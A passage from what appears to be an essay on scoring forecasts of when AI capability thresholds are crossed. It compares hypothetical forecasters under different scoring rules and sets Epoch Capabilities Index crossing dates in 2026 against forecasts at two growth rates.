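| Ben | year 5 | 2.6 years | 0% | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Cleo | year 3.5 | 1.1 years | 39% | 0.37 | 20 | 8 |

Ana ranks first on the date, Cleo on the deadline and Ben on the level, but only Cleo described the process correctly. Ana came closest on the date because her steady trend happened to cross the threshold soon after a jump she didn't expect. Ben was right about the growth between jumps, so his forecast looked best until the jump came.

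Under a logarithmic score, Ana and Ben would receive an infinite penalty for giving no chance to something that happened. A less severe alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the squared errors over every possible deadline. Ana scores 0.6, Cleo 0.7 and Ben 2.6, where lower is better. One crossing therefore can't show that Cleo's forecast was the best of the three. Showing that would take many thresholds, preferably in several independent series.

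Forecasters also need to know how they will be scored, because the best date to give depends on it. The median is best if the penalty is the size of the error, and the mean is best if the penalty is the squared error. In the earlier example of a threshold one random jump away, the median wait is about eight months and the mean is a year. A forecaster who gives the mean but is scored on the size of the error can lose to a worse forecaster.

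Scoring forecasts on dates rather than levels has the advantage that stretching the scale doesn't change when a threshold is reached. But a forecast can score well or badly on a single threshold by luck, as the ECI shows. The table shows when the frontier should have reached four levels at Epoch's faster and slower rates, starting from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.06 in November 2025.

| ECI level | Reached | Forecast at 15.5 points a year | Forecast at 8.3 points a year |
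|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 5 March 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 10 May 2026 |
| 160 | 23 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| 162 | 9 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 16 December 2026 |
| 163 | early September 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |

The faster rate was closer at all four levels. It missed the date for 162 by a week, but missed the date for 163 by almost two months. The frontier had stayed at 162.5 over the summer, then passed 163, 164 and 165 within a few days. A forecaster judged on just one of these levels could look excellent or mediocre depending on the threshold chosen.

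Forecasts of dates also take a long time to score, and the earlier dates come due first. By late 2026, a forecast that the horizon would reach a month and a half by mid-2026 had failed, while a forecast of 2031 was still open. Counting only the settled forecasts would favor forecasters who predicted later dates, even though their forecasts had not yet been tested. Asking every forecaster for the probability that the threshold will be crossed by the end of each year avoids this, because they all answer the same question and are scored on the same day.
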